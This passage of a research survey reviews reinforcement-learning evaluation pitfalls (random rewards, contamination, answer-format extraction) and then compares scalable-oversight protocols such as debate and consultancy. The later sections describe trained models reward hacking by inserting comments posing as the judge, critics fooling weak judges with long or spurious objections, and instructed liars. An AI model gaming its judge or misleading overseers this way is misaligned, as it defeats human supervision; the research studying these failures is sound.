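The results from Khatri and colleagues also cast doubt on Li's ranking of online methods. They chose CISPO as the loss for their final recipe, whereas it scored 0.2% and 5.2% in Li's experiments. CISPO weights each token by how much its probability has changed since the policy wrote the answer, and it limits these weights. Li kept the weights between 0.8 and 1.2, and 73% to 85% of them hit a limit. Khatri and colleagues used no lower limit and found little difference between upper limits of 4, 5 and 8. Li's runs also produced invalid values for the KL divergence, a sign of numerical failure, so they are poor evidence about CISPO itself.

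These curves forecast the results of longer training for a given model and dataset, and Khatri and colleagues leave forecasting across model sizes to future work. They did train a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, and its progress also followed a predictable curve, but two design choices had different effects on it. Computing the final layer at higher numerical precision made little difference to their recipe at 8B but helped on Scout. With GSPO, some 8B runs that broke down recovered after a restart from an earlier checkpoint, while Scout runs kept failing. Scout also has a different architecture, so size may not be the cause.

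Forecasts are less reliable when the test differs from the training task. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO twice, once on math and once on math and code. They fitted the S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350. Both curves fitted the early scores almost perfectly and were often hard to tell apart. In the later steps, the math run followed the straight line more closely, while the mixed run leveled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. The forecasts were good for math but erratic for coding and planning. A close fit to early training therefore doesn't show whether a method has a ceiling nearby, so it isn't enough to rank methods by their ceilings.

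Experimenters may be able to use pretraining loss to forecast results across models. The 2026 paper *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports that a model's loss on held-out pretraining text strongly predicts its score after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and that this relationship became more regular with more reinforcement learning. Some of the models had only 50 million parameters. To forecast a ranking this way, an experimenter would have to fit the relationship separately for each method, then test the prediction on a larger model left out of the fit.

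## The base model's training data: why random rewards improved Qwen and not Llama

All of Li's models came from the Qwen 2.5 family, a common choice. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in verifiable rewards. Of the 46 that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. If the effect of a training method depends on what a model family learned in pretraining, most of these results may not carry over to other models.

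In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model specialized in mathematics, and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

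### Five rewards, ten models

Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4%. Shao and colleagues trained it with five different rewards and kept everything else the same.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer out of 64 | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box (the LaTeX command that marks a final answer) | +13.8 |

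They then ran the same rewards on nine other models. Rewarding wrong answers also helped the two general-purpose Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Only correct rewards clearly improved the two OLMo 2 models. Smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for example, took about 100 steps to start improving and gained only 4.9 points on AMC, another set of competition problems.

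Random rewards add more than 20 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so a 20-point gain on that model is not good evidence that a new training method works. Shao and colleagues checked two published methods for this problem, one that rewards agreement with the majority answer on unlabeled test problems and one that trains on a single example. Both worked about as well as correct rewards on Qwen models but often brought no gain on other model families.

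The base model also affects how methods rank. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores only 5 points higher when trained with a reward for correct answers than with a reward for wrong ones. Two methods can therefore nearly tie on this model even if one would be far better at teaching a model something new. Model families also differ in how much reward noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were flipped.

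### Clipping and the habit of writing code

Random rewards shouldn't teach a model anything on average. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so rewards above the group's average balance those below it. If most of the rewarded answers are correct, so are most of the penalized ones.

Clipping upsets this balance. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and let $A$ be the answer's advantage, which is positive if its reward was above the group's average. For each token, GRPO maximizes

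$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function replaces values below 0.8 with 0.8 and values above 1.2 with 1.2. With random rewards, positive and negative advantages are equally likely.

| Ratio $\rho$ | Push if $A$ is positive | Push if $A$ is negative | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Up | None | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Up | Down | None |
| Above 1.2 | None | Down | Down |

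Clipping therefore tends to pull a token's probability back toward its old value. But a token that started with a probability above 0.83 can't reach a ratio of 1.2, because probabilities can't exceed 1, so clipping can raise that token's probability but not lower it. Over many updates, this should strengthen whatever the model already does with high confidence.

One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code as part of a solution, although the model cannot run it. Before training, 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers contained code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If every answer that switched to code became as accurate as the answers that already used it, the switch would add about 10 points (0.306 × 32.9), roughly half of the gain from random rewards.

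Shao and colleagues also forced every answer to begin with a sentence announcing a Python solution. This raised the untrained model's score by 15.0 points and lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points. In another test, they withheld the reward from any answer containing the word "python". The reward for boxed answers then no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the reward for wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH-500. Writing code is therefore part of the explanation, but other habits must matter too.

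The evidence about clipping is mixed. When Shao and colleagues turned it off, random rewards brought no reliable gain over 650 steps, though results varied widely between seeds and some runs improved. They originally left the exact mechanism open, but in a February 2026 revision they present clipping as the explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had disputed this two months earlier in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Training without clipping often improved the model, and training with clipping sometimes made it worse. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because the unclipped part averages to zero under random rewards, so a small correction in a constant direction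 can outweigh it over hundreds of updates.

### Contamination and a clean benchmark

Qwen may also have seen the test problems during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and asking them to continue. The table shows how often a model reproduced the rest exactly.

| Test set (number of problems) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
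|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva Math (272) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 (100) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, many of which can't be solved without the missing text. Llama answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, which was released after Qwen 2.5, Qwen scored 2.0% and Llama 1.0%. Mathematical skill alone wouldn't let a model reproduce the wording of a problem, and the contrast between the old and new tests is strong evidence that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500.

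Wu and colleagues then built a benchmark that no model could have memorized. Their program, RandomCalculation, generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of such numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others, in separate runs with five-step and ten-step expressions. Exact answers were rare because many solutions are long decimals, so the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers.

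With correct rewards, the model improved steadily, eventually beating the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500.

Moving from MATH-500 to RandomCalculation changed more than contamination. The new problems are bare arithmetic instead of competition math, the model trained on different data, and habits that help with one kind of problem may not help with the other. Random rewards could have failed for any of these reasons. AIME 2025 is closer to the original task, and its questions are newer than all the models Shao and colleagues trained. On AIME 2025, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This fits the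 contamination account, but the test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the network. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards for wrong answers made the correct answers to MATH-500 more predictable to the model, but made the full text of problems and answers less predictable. In Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. They also found that copying activations from layers up to the 20th of the trained Qwen model into the untrained one recovered much of the gain, while the same procedure recovered almost nothing in Llama.

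These experiments show that training changed something specific in Qwen, but they don't establish that it was memory. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question the model solved by switching to code would also meet this definition. The Minerva Math results also count against the contamination account. Yan and colleagues report that Minerva Math and MATH-500 gained the most from spurious rewards, yet Qwen could complete almost none of the Minerva problems in Wu and colleagues' test. The model could still have memorized some answers without the wording of the questions.

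Contamination and clipping are compatible explanations. Clipping favors tokens that already have a high probability, and these include the tokens of a memorized answer. Wu and colleagues make this argument themselves. The disagreement is mainly about whether training amplified memorized answers, a way of solving problems, or both.

### Are stronger models better at using random rewards?

Chen and colleagues proposed a third explanation, that models gain from random rewards when they already solve most of the training problems. They tested it on a distilled Llama 8B model, which had been trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers. With random rewards and no clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down around step 150. It also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model that may have been trained on the same test problems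 as the 7B version, had no comparable gain. When Chen and colleagues trained the 7B Qwen model on harder problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

So the effect isn't unique to Qwen, and contamination isn't enough to produce it. But the experiment doesn't rule out contamination as a cause, because Chen and colleagues say that both the distilled model's Llama base and its teacher show signs of having seen MATH-500.

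Their theory has a larger gap. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct. Add up the correct answers' rewards, each measured from the group's average. With correct rewards, this total push toward correct answers is

$$n\Big(1 - \frac{n}{G}\Big)$$

For 12 correct answers out of 16, it equals 3. Chen and colleagues calculated how much of this push random rewards destroy on average, which is

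$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

This also equals 3. The two expressions are identical for every $n$, so random rewards give no average push toward correct answers, however strong the model is. The theory explains why stronger models have steadier training curves, but not why accuracy should rise. The variance of the push is $n(G-n)/4G$, which falls from 1 when 8 of 16 answers are correct to 0.44 when 14 are.

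### Two checkpoints, the same answers and the same coin flips

Qwen and Llama differ in architecture and pretraining data. They also generate different answers during training, so each learns from different text. Comparing them can show that the model family matters, but not which of these differences is responsible.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removed most of these differences by comparing two checkpoints of the same model, OLMo 2 7B. One came from the end of main pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens. The other had seen only 5 billion more tokens (about 0.1%) and came from the start of mid-training, when the developers switched to a smaller set of high-quality and task-focused text.

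Mao and colleagues had each checkpoint answer newly generated grade-school math problems. They saved the answers, assigned random rewards to them, and trained both checkpoints on each saved set, using LoRA with the same initial LoRA weights. They ran each of the four combinations of answer set and trained checkpoint 16 times, with 500 updates per run. In each repetition, both checkpoints trained on the same answers with the same rewards.

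| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers. Mao and colleagues held the architecture, size, answers and rewards fixed, so the cause must be something in the learner's weights. Chen and colleagues' account is incomplete, because the quality of the answers can't be the whole explanation. Memorized test questions are an unlikely cause, since the problems were new.

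The gains varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. With the earlier checkpoint's answers, the later checkpoint's best run gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. With its own answers, the gain depended less on one run, and the average without the best run was still 11.7 points. This experiment isn't enough to identify what changed in the weights. The later checkpoint had seen a different kind of text and was already better at these problems.

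Mao and colleagues also trained OLMo checkpoints in the usual way, on new answers that the checkpoints generated themselves. At the end of main pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. At the first mid-training checkpoint, random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points, mostly because four of the eight runs ended with accuracies between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints tested, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. The effect of random rewards therefore varies between OLMo checkpoints as well as between model families.

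The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues trained a later mid-training checkpoint on questions made of random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, one of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23% at any evaluation. Naming the task in the prompt may be enough, in some runs, to bring out a skill the model already has, though Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned to produce its answers more reliably.

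### What the 82% measures

Some gains come from a change in where the model writes its answer. Strict and flexible matching gave different rankings in Li's experiments. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured the same problem in released models that other groups had trained on math with reinforcement learning.

Lyu generated answers from each trained model and its base model, then scored the same text twice. The first score came from an extractor, a program that finds the final answer, copied from public evaluation code. Most of the gains in the main result came from extractors that look first for an answer in a box. The second came from Lyu's own extractor, which accepts a clearly stated answer in a box or in ordinary text. The share of the gain due to format is

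$$\text{format share} = \frac{\text{gain with public extractor} - \text{gain with Lyu's extractor}}{\text{gain with public extractor}}$$

On the ARC-Challenge science questions, for example, one model gained 30.6 points with extractors that read only boxed answers, but 9.8 points with Lyu's extractor on the same text. Format accounted for 68% of the larger gain, because the base model had often given the right answer without a box.

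The 82% in Lyu's main result is an average over 46 comparisons, covering four pairs of 7B models from the SimpleRL project and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics (ARC-Challenge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro). Lyu included only comparisons in which the public extractor showed a clear gain and Lyu's extractor could read enough of both models' answers. On average, the gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's, so the other 18.5 points were due to format.

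On free-form math problems, both models already boxed almost every answer, and the format gain measured with the box-only extractors was close to zero, so the figure doesn't mean that 82% of what reinforcement learning teaches is formatting. It isn't an estimate of how inflated published scores are, because Lyu didn't reproduce any published evaluation. It rests mostly on Qwen, since the one Mistral pair supplied only two of the 46 comparisons.

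Within these limits, the result is fairly robust. With language models reading the answers instead of Lyu's extractor, the format share was 77%. Including every comparison with a nonzero reported gain lowered it to 75%. The choice of public extractor mattered more. The share was 83% to 85% with two that read only boxed answers, but 56% with one that also searches the rest of the text.

The result didn't hold for the one larger pair Lyu could measure. For a 32B Qwen model trained with a different recipe, the format share was 2.1%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. That base model already boxed its answers when asked. The difference may not be due to size, because the recipe and the base model also changed.

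### Controls for the base model

A random-reward arm shows how much a model improves without any information about which answers are right. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including one as a standard check. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards raised the MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than random rewards did. The 7.7-point difference is better evidence of what the correct rewards contributed than the full gain. If two methods use different algorithms, each needs its own random arm, because clipping and other details can change what random rewards do. For DPO, the natural equivalent is to pick the preferred answer in each pair by coin flip.

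A random-reward control needs more than one run because a single run can miss the effect. In the OLMo experiment with large gains, half of the runs improved sharply. If each run has a one-half chance of showing the effect, five runs will all miss it only about 3% of the time. A second control that rewards only the answer format can show how much of a gain comes from formatting.

Experimenters should test every method on at least two model families with different pretraining data. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B don't count as two, and a Llama model trained on another model's answers may no longer behave like an ordinary Llama. OLMo is a useful second family because its pretraining data is public and researchers can search it for test questions. If a method wins on one family and loses on the other, experimenters should report the interaction instead of an average.

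The test set should be newer than every model in the comparison, including any teacher model. This is harder with newer models. Yan and colleagues found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. An easy check, used by Wu and colleagues, is to truncate the test problems and see whether the model can complete them, but a model that fails to complete a question may still have memorized its answer. New tests tend to be small. At 15% accuracy, a score on 30 problems has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so experimenters may need to add generated problems to detect a realistic difference between methods.

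Finally, the untrained model needs a prompt that suits it. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template greatly lowered the base models' scores on MATH-500. Much of the apparent gain from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B disappears when the untrained model is tested without the template. In the follow-up post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt without any training, almost as much as random rewards did. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that most of the base scores in seven reinforcement learning papers were lower than the official ones.

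A low base score inflates the gain of every method trained from that model. It can also distort the ranking, because a method that only repairs the format may look as good as one that improves the reasoning. Experimenters can avoid this by trying several prompts on the base model, using separate problems to choose the best one, and doing the same for each trained model. If they save all the outputs, they can rescore them with a second extractor without repeating the training.

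## Comparing debate with other oversight protocols: choosing judge, agent and questions

In most of the experiments so far, the policy's answers could be scored by something more reliable than the policy, such as a known solution, a test suite or a larger model. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a model when no such scorer exists because the model is better at the task than its judge. A weak judge rewards wrong answers that look right, and training then produces more of them.

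Researchers have proposed several protocols to help the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a strong model, called the agent, argue for opposite answers, and the judge picks the winner. The hope is that a lie is hard to defend against an equally able opponent, so training models to win debates would make them honest. In consultancy, the judge questions a single agent, which argues for one answer. In the simplest baseline, the judge answers alone.

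An experimenter needs questions with known answers and an agent with an advantage over the judge. The experimenter can let the agents read an article while the judge sees only the passages they quote, make the agent a stronger model than the judge, or give the agent a tool that the judge lacks, such as a calculator. These advantages create different problems for the judge. A judge who can't see the article lacks information that a quote can supply, while a less capable judge may have all the information it needs and still fail to follow the argument. The second problem is closer to the one people face when supervising a superhuman system.

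### Hidden articles and visible problems

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared these protocols on nine tasks, using 128 two-option questions from each. In three tasks, the agents could read an article that the judge could not. In another five, which covered math, logic, science and general knowledge, nothing was hidden from the judge. The remaining task combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the agents, and four models were each tested as the judge. The table shows how debate changed each judge's accuracy compared with answering alone.

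| Judge | Article hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

When the article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest. When nothing was hidden, debate clearly helped only GPT-3.5, and that result wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for testing four judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so its result is not much evidence about weak judges supervising strong agents.

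The hidden-text result is also weaker evidence for debate than it looks, because debate may have helped mainly by passing on information, rather than by leading the debaters to expose each other's errors. All the judges did best when they read the article themselves. Kenton and colleagues also point to an earlier experiment on one of the same tasks, in which quotes alone helped the judge more than quotes combined with arguments.

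Other changes to the setup made little difference. One round of debate worked as well as three, and choosing the most persuasive of four arguments didn't help. The researchers read 12 logic-task debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly and traced 11 of the errors to the judge's faulty logic. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw, but the judge didn't take this into account.

### Who chooses the side

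Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of text task in 2024, but the consultant had no choice of side. The experimenters ran each question twice, once with the consultant arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one. Let $q$ be the share of cases in which the consultant argues for the right answer, and $t$ the share in which the judge believes it, whether or not it is right. The judge's accuracy is then

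$$q\,t + (1-q)(1-t)$$

With assigned sides, $q$ is 0.5, and a judge who can't tell good arguments from bad ones has 50% accuracy for every value of $t$, even if it could have answered many of the questions alone.

Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would choose itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer 88% of the time on tasks with an article, 84% on text tasks without one and 71% on the image task. If the consultant is right 84% of the time and the judge believes it 90% of the time, whether or not it is right, the judge's accuracy is 77%. It would be 50% if the consultant were assigned the right answer half the time, even though the judge is equally bad at telling right answers from wrong ones in both cases.

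For the matching "open debate", the team reused its existing debates and noted which debater had the side that Gemini would have chosen. Debate's overall accuracy therefore stayed the same, but the change in consultancy's accuracy was enough to reverse the result. Open consultancy beat open debate on the hidden-article tasks. On the other tasks, the two were about equal with the strongest judge, and consultancy was ahead with the weaker ones.

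Debate's main advantage doesn't show up in average accuracy, though. In open consultancy, judges believed the agent about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they caught many more of its wrong choices, but they also rejected some right ones. If the judge's verdicts are used as training rewards, catching wrong answers may matter more, because rewarding an agent's mistakes reinforces them.

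### Scoring the agent's incentive

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the agent picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer on more than 90% of a sample of math questions, so OpenTrust would beat most real protocols on accuracy while providing no oversight. The usual remedy is to compare debate with assigned consultancy, but that baseline is weak because in half the cases the judge hears only an argument for the wrong answer.

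Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much an agent gains by telling the truth. It requires two runs of the protocol for each question, one in which the agent argues for the true answer and one in which it argues for the false answer:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p(\text{true}) - \log p(\text{false})$$

Each $p$ is the probability that the judge gives to the answer the agent argued for. Suppose the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. The difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29, so the agent has a small incentive to be honest. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1 because they come from separate conversations. OpenTrust scores zero, since the judge gives both agents a probability of 1.

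The same example shows how the new measure can disagree with judge accuracy. The judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 in one conversation and 0.4 in the other, an average of 0.6. A judge who answers alone and always gives it 0.6 has the same average, but the score is log 0.6 − log 0.4, or 0.41, so an agent rewarded for agreeing with this judge has more reason to be truthful than the consultant does. In a debate where both sides speak at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the agent takes, so the measure reduces to a form of judge accuracy.

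Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues demonstrated the measure on 100 questions from GSM8K, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. Logarithms become infinite when the judge gives an answer zero probability, so the researchers used a squared-error version that simplifies to $2\,[p(\text{true}) - p(\text{false})]$.

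| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate's lead over the judge alone is small. The scores mean that the judge gave the true answer a probability of about 85% on average after a debate and 81% without one. An accuracy at that level, measured on 100 questions, has a standard error of about 4 points, so the lead may be due to chance.

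Consultancy's score is far too low to be due to chance, but the reason is uncertain. The researchers suggest that asking questions made the judge easier to manipulate, because the protocol with one argument and no questions did much better. But the two protocols also used different prompts, and only the consultant's told the agent that it didn't matter whether its arguments were correct. Running both protocols with the same prompt would show how much the questions contribute to the gap.

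The measure's inventors acknowledge three limits. First, the dishonest agent is a model instructed to argue for a false answer, and a model that had learned to deceive might argue differently. Second, the experimenter has to know the true answers, so a protocol may look good only on the kind of questions people can already check. Third, average scores can hide rare failures, which could be the most dangerous ones.

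### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal returned to questions with no information hidden from the judge and let both agents choose their positions. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge from the same developer labeled the solution correct or incorrect. In the open consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The team added math in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026).

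They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". A label's F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it uses the label with the share of cases deserving that label that it finds. If 60.8% of solutions were correct, a judge that accepted every solution would be right 60.8% of the time but would have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Task | Agent / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead over consultancy in plain accuracy |
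|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | +10.8 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | +0.6 |
| Math | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +2.5 |
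| Math | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | +5.0 |
| Math | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | +1.5 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. But on math, the judges did worse after hearing the proposer defend its solution than after reading the solution alone. Compared with reading the solution alone, debate had a sizable lead in only four rows and fell behind in the last row. The size of debate's lead also depends on the metric. For the larger Qwen pair on math, debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points in macro-F1 but only 2.5 in accuracy.

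The baseline's prompt also affected the result. On code, debate's lead over consultancy for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points under a simpler judge prompt, because consultancy improved while debate barely changed. Comparisons of preference losses have the same tuning problem with learning rates.

Wherever debate helped in the original experiments, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Among the correct verdicts the team reviewed, the 20B gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% once a critic took part. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, and the pairs also differed in general ability. But researchers can easily test whether the critic is better than the judge before an experiment, by having both label the same solutions separately.

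Even successful judges relied heavily on the critic. The 35B Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it found) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges adopting a better model's verdict. If so, the result depends on the critic being honest, which is also OpenTrust's weakness. This setup did not reward the critic for misleading the judge.

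A single critique worked as well as a full debate with rebuttals, which matches the 2024 finding on the number of rounds. Debate again needed a reasonably capable judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with three other oversight games at different gaps in ability. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, but every protocol did worse as the gap widened.

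### Training the debaters

All of these experiments used prompted models, while the 2018 proposal was to train them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, was an early test of training. They trained models to win debates with assigned sides about articles the judge could not see, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points. Training consultants to persuade did not produce this gain. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on people who rely too much on AI advice, the strongest baseline in this line of work was double consultancy, where the judge hears a separate consultant for each answer but the two never respond to each other. It is a fairer baseline for debate than ordinary consultancy because it isolates what the exchange between debaters adds.

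In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class without hiding information or assigning answers. The model solved competition math problems, then acted as a critic of its own solutions. A frozen, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. A third arm used a verifiable reward to show how well training could go with correct answers.

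Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for the verifiable reward, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the other two. The baseline's accuracy fell after its peak while its reward kept rising, the same overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the baseline's solutions included comments written as if by the judge or the critic. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters more than the higher peak because nobody can tell when to stop training without known answers.

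Slower learning by the solver is another possible explanation. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so it may have taken longer to find the judge's weaknesses. The three baseline runs differed only in their seeds, so they can't test this explanation, but a baseline run with the lower learning rate and smaller effective batch could.

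The 2.1-point difference in peaks is also less certain than the reported 99.9% probability suggests. That figure treats several answers to the same problem as independent, which overstates the certainty, as the paper acknowledges. The debate arm also pooled four runs with different critic settings. With four runs against three, the sample-size formula gives 80% power to detect 2.1 points only if the standard deviation between runs is about 1 point or less.

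Unlike in the prompted experiments, an extra round helped when the judge was very weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Accuracy held up best when the solver could answer the critique, less well with a critique alone and worst with neither. But each added turn also reduced the share of the training batch devoted to the first solution, from all of it to a half and then a third, so slower learning could again explain part of the pattern.

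Training also exposed a problem that may not appear in prompted debates. In early runs without a word limit, the critic learned to write long critiques and won almost every time because the judge favored them. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The 2026 team cites another group's math experiment in which the solver's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

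In one test, the team told the solver to give wrong answers, then trained it as before. Accuracy still climbed to about the same peak as without the instruction. Similarly, a critic told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them, because only attacks earned a reward. Since rewards can soon change the behavior an agent was instructed to start with, a protocol that handles an instructed liar well may still fail against dishonesty that training itself produces.

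Training experiments can also be uninformative if the model is too small. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained 1-billion-parameter Llama models on a more complex protocol, in which one model breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates the probability that each part is true. The paper reports that the models settled into useless strategies. But even before training, the estimating model sometimes failed to produce a valid probability, and some of these failures received perfect scores. The useless strategies may therefore be due to the model's size and the scoring rather than the protocol.

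### People as judges

The aim is for people to oversee AI, but most of these experiments used a weaker model as the judge instead of a person. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of judge in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using 100 pairs of claims about little-known science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent. Each judge answered before and after the debate.

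| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People's accuracy improved significantly with debate but went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. These results favor debate less strongly than they appear to. The consultant argued for each side equally often, so a judge who simply trusted the consultant would score near 50%. The two groups also started 10 points apart. Their final scores differ by 8.8 points, with a standard error of about 7.6 for groups of roughly 90 and 80 people.

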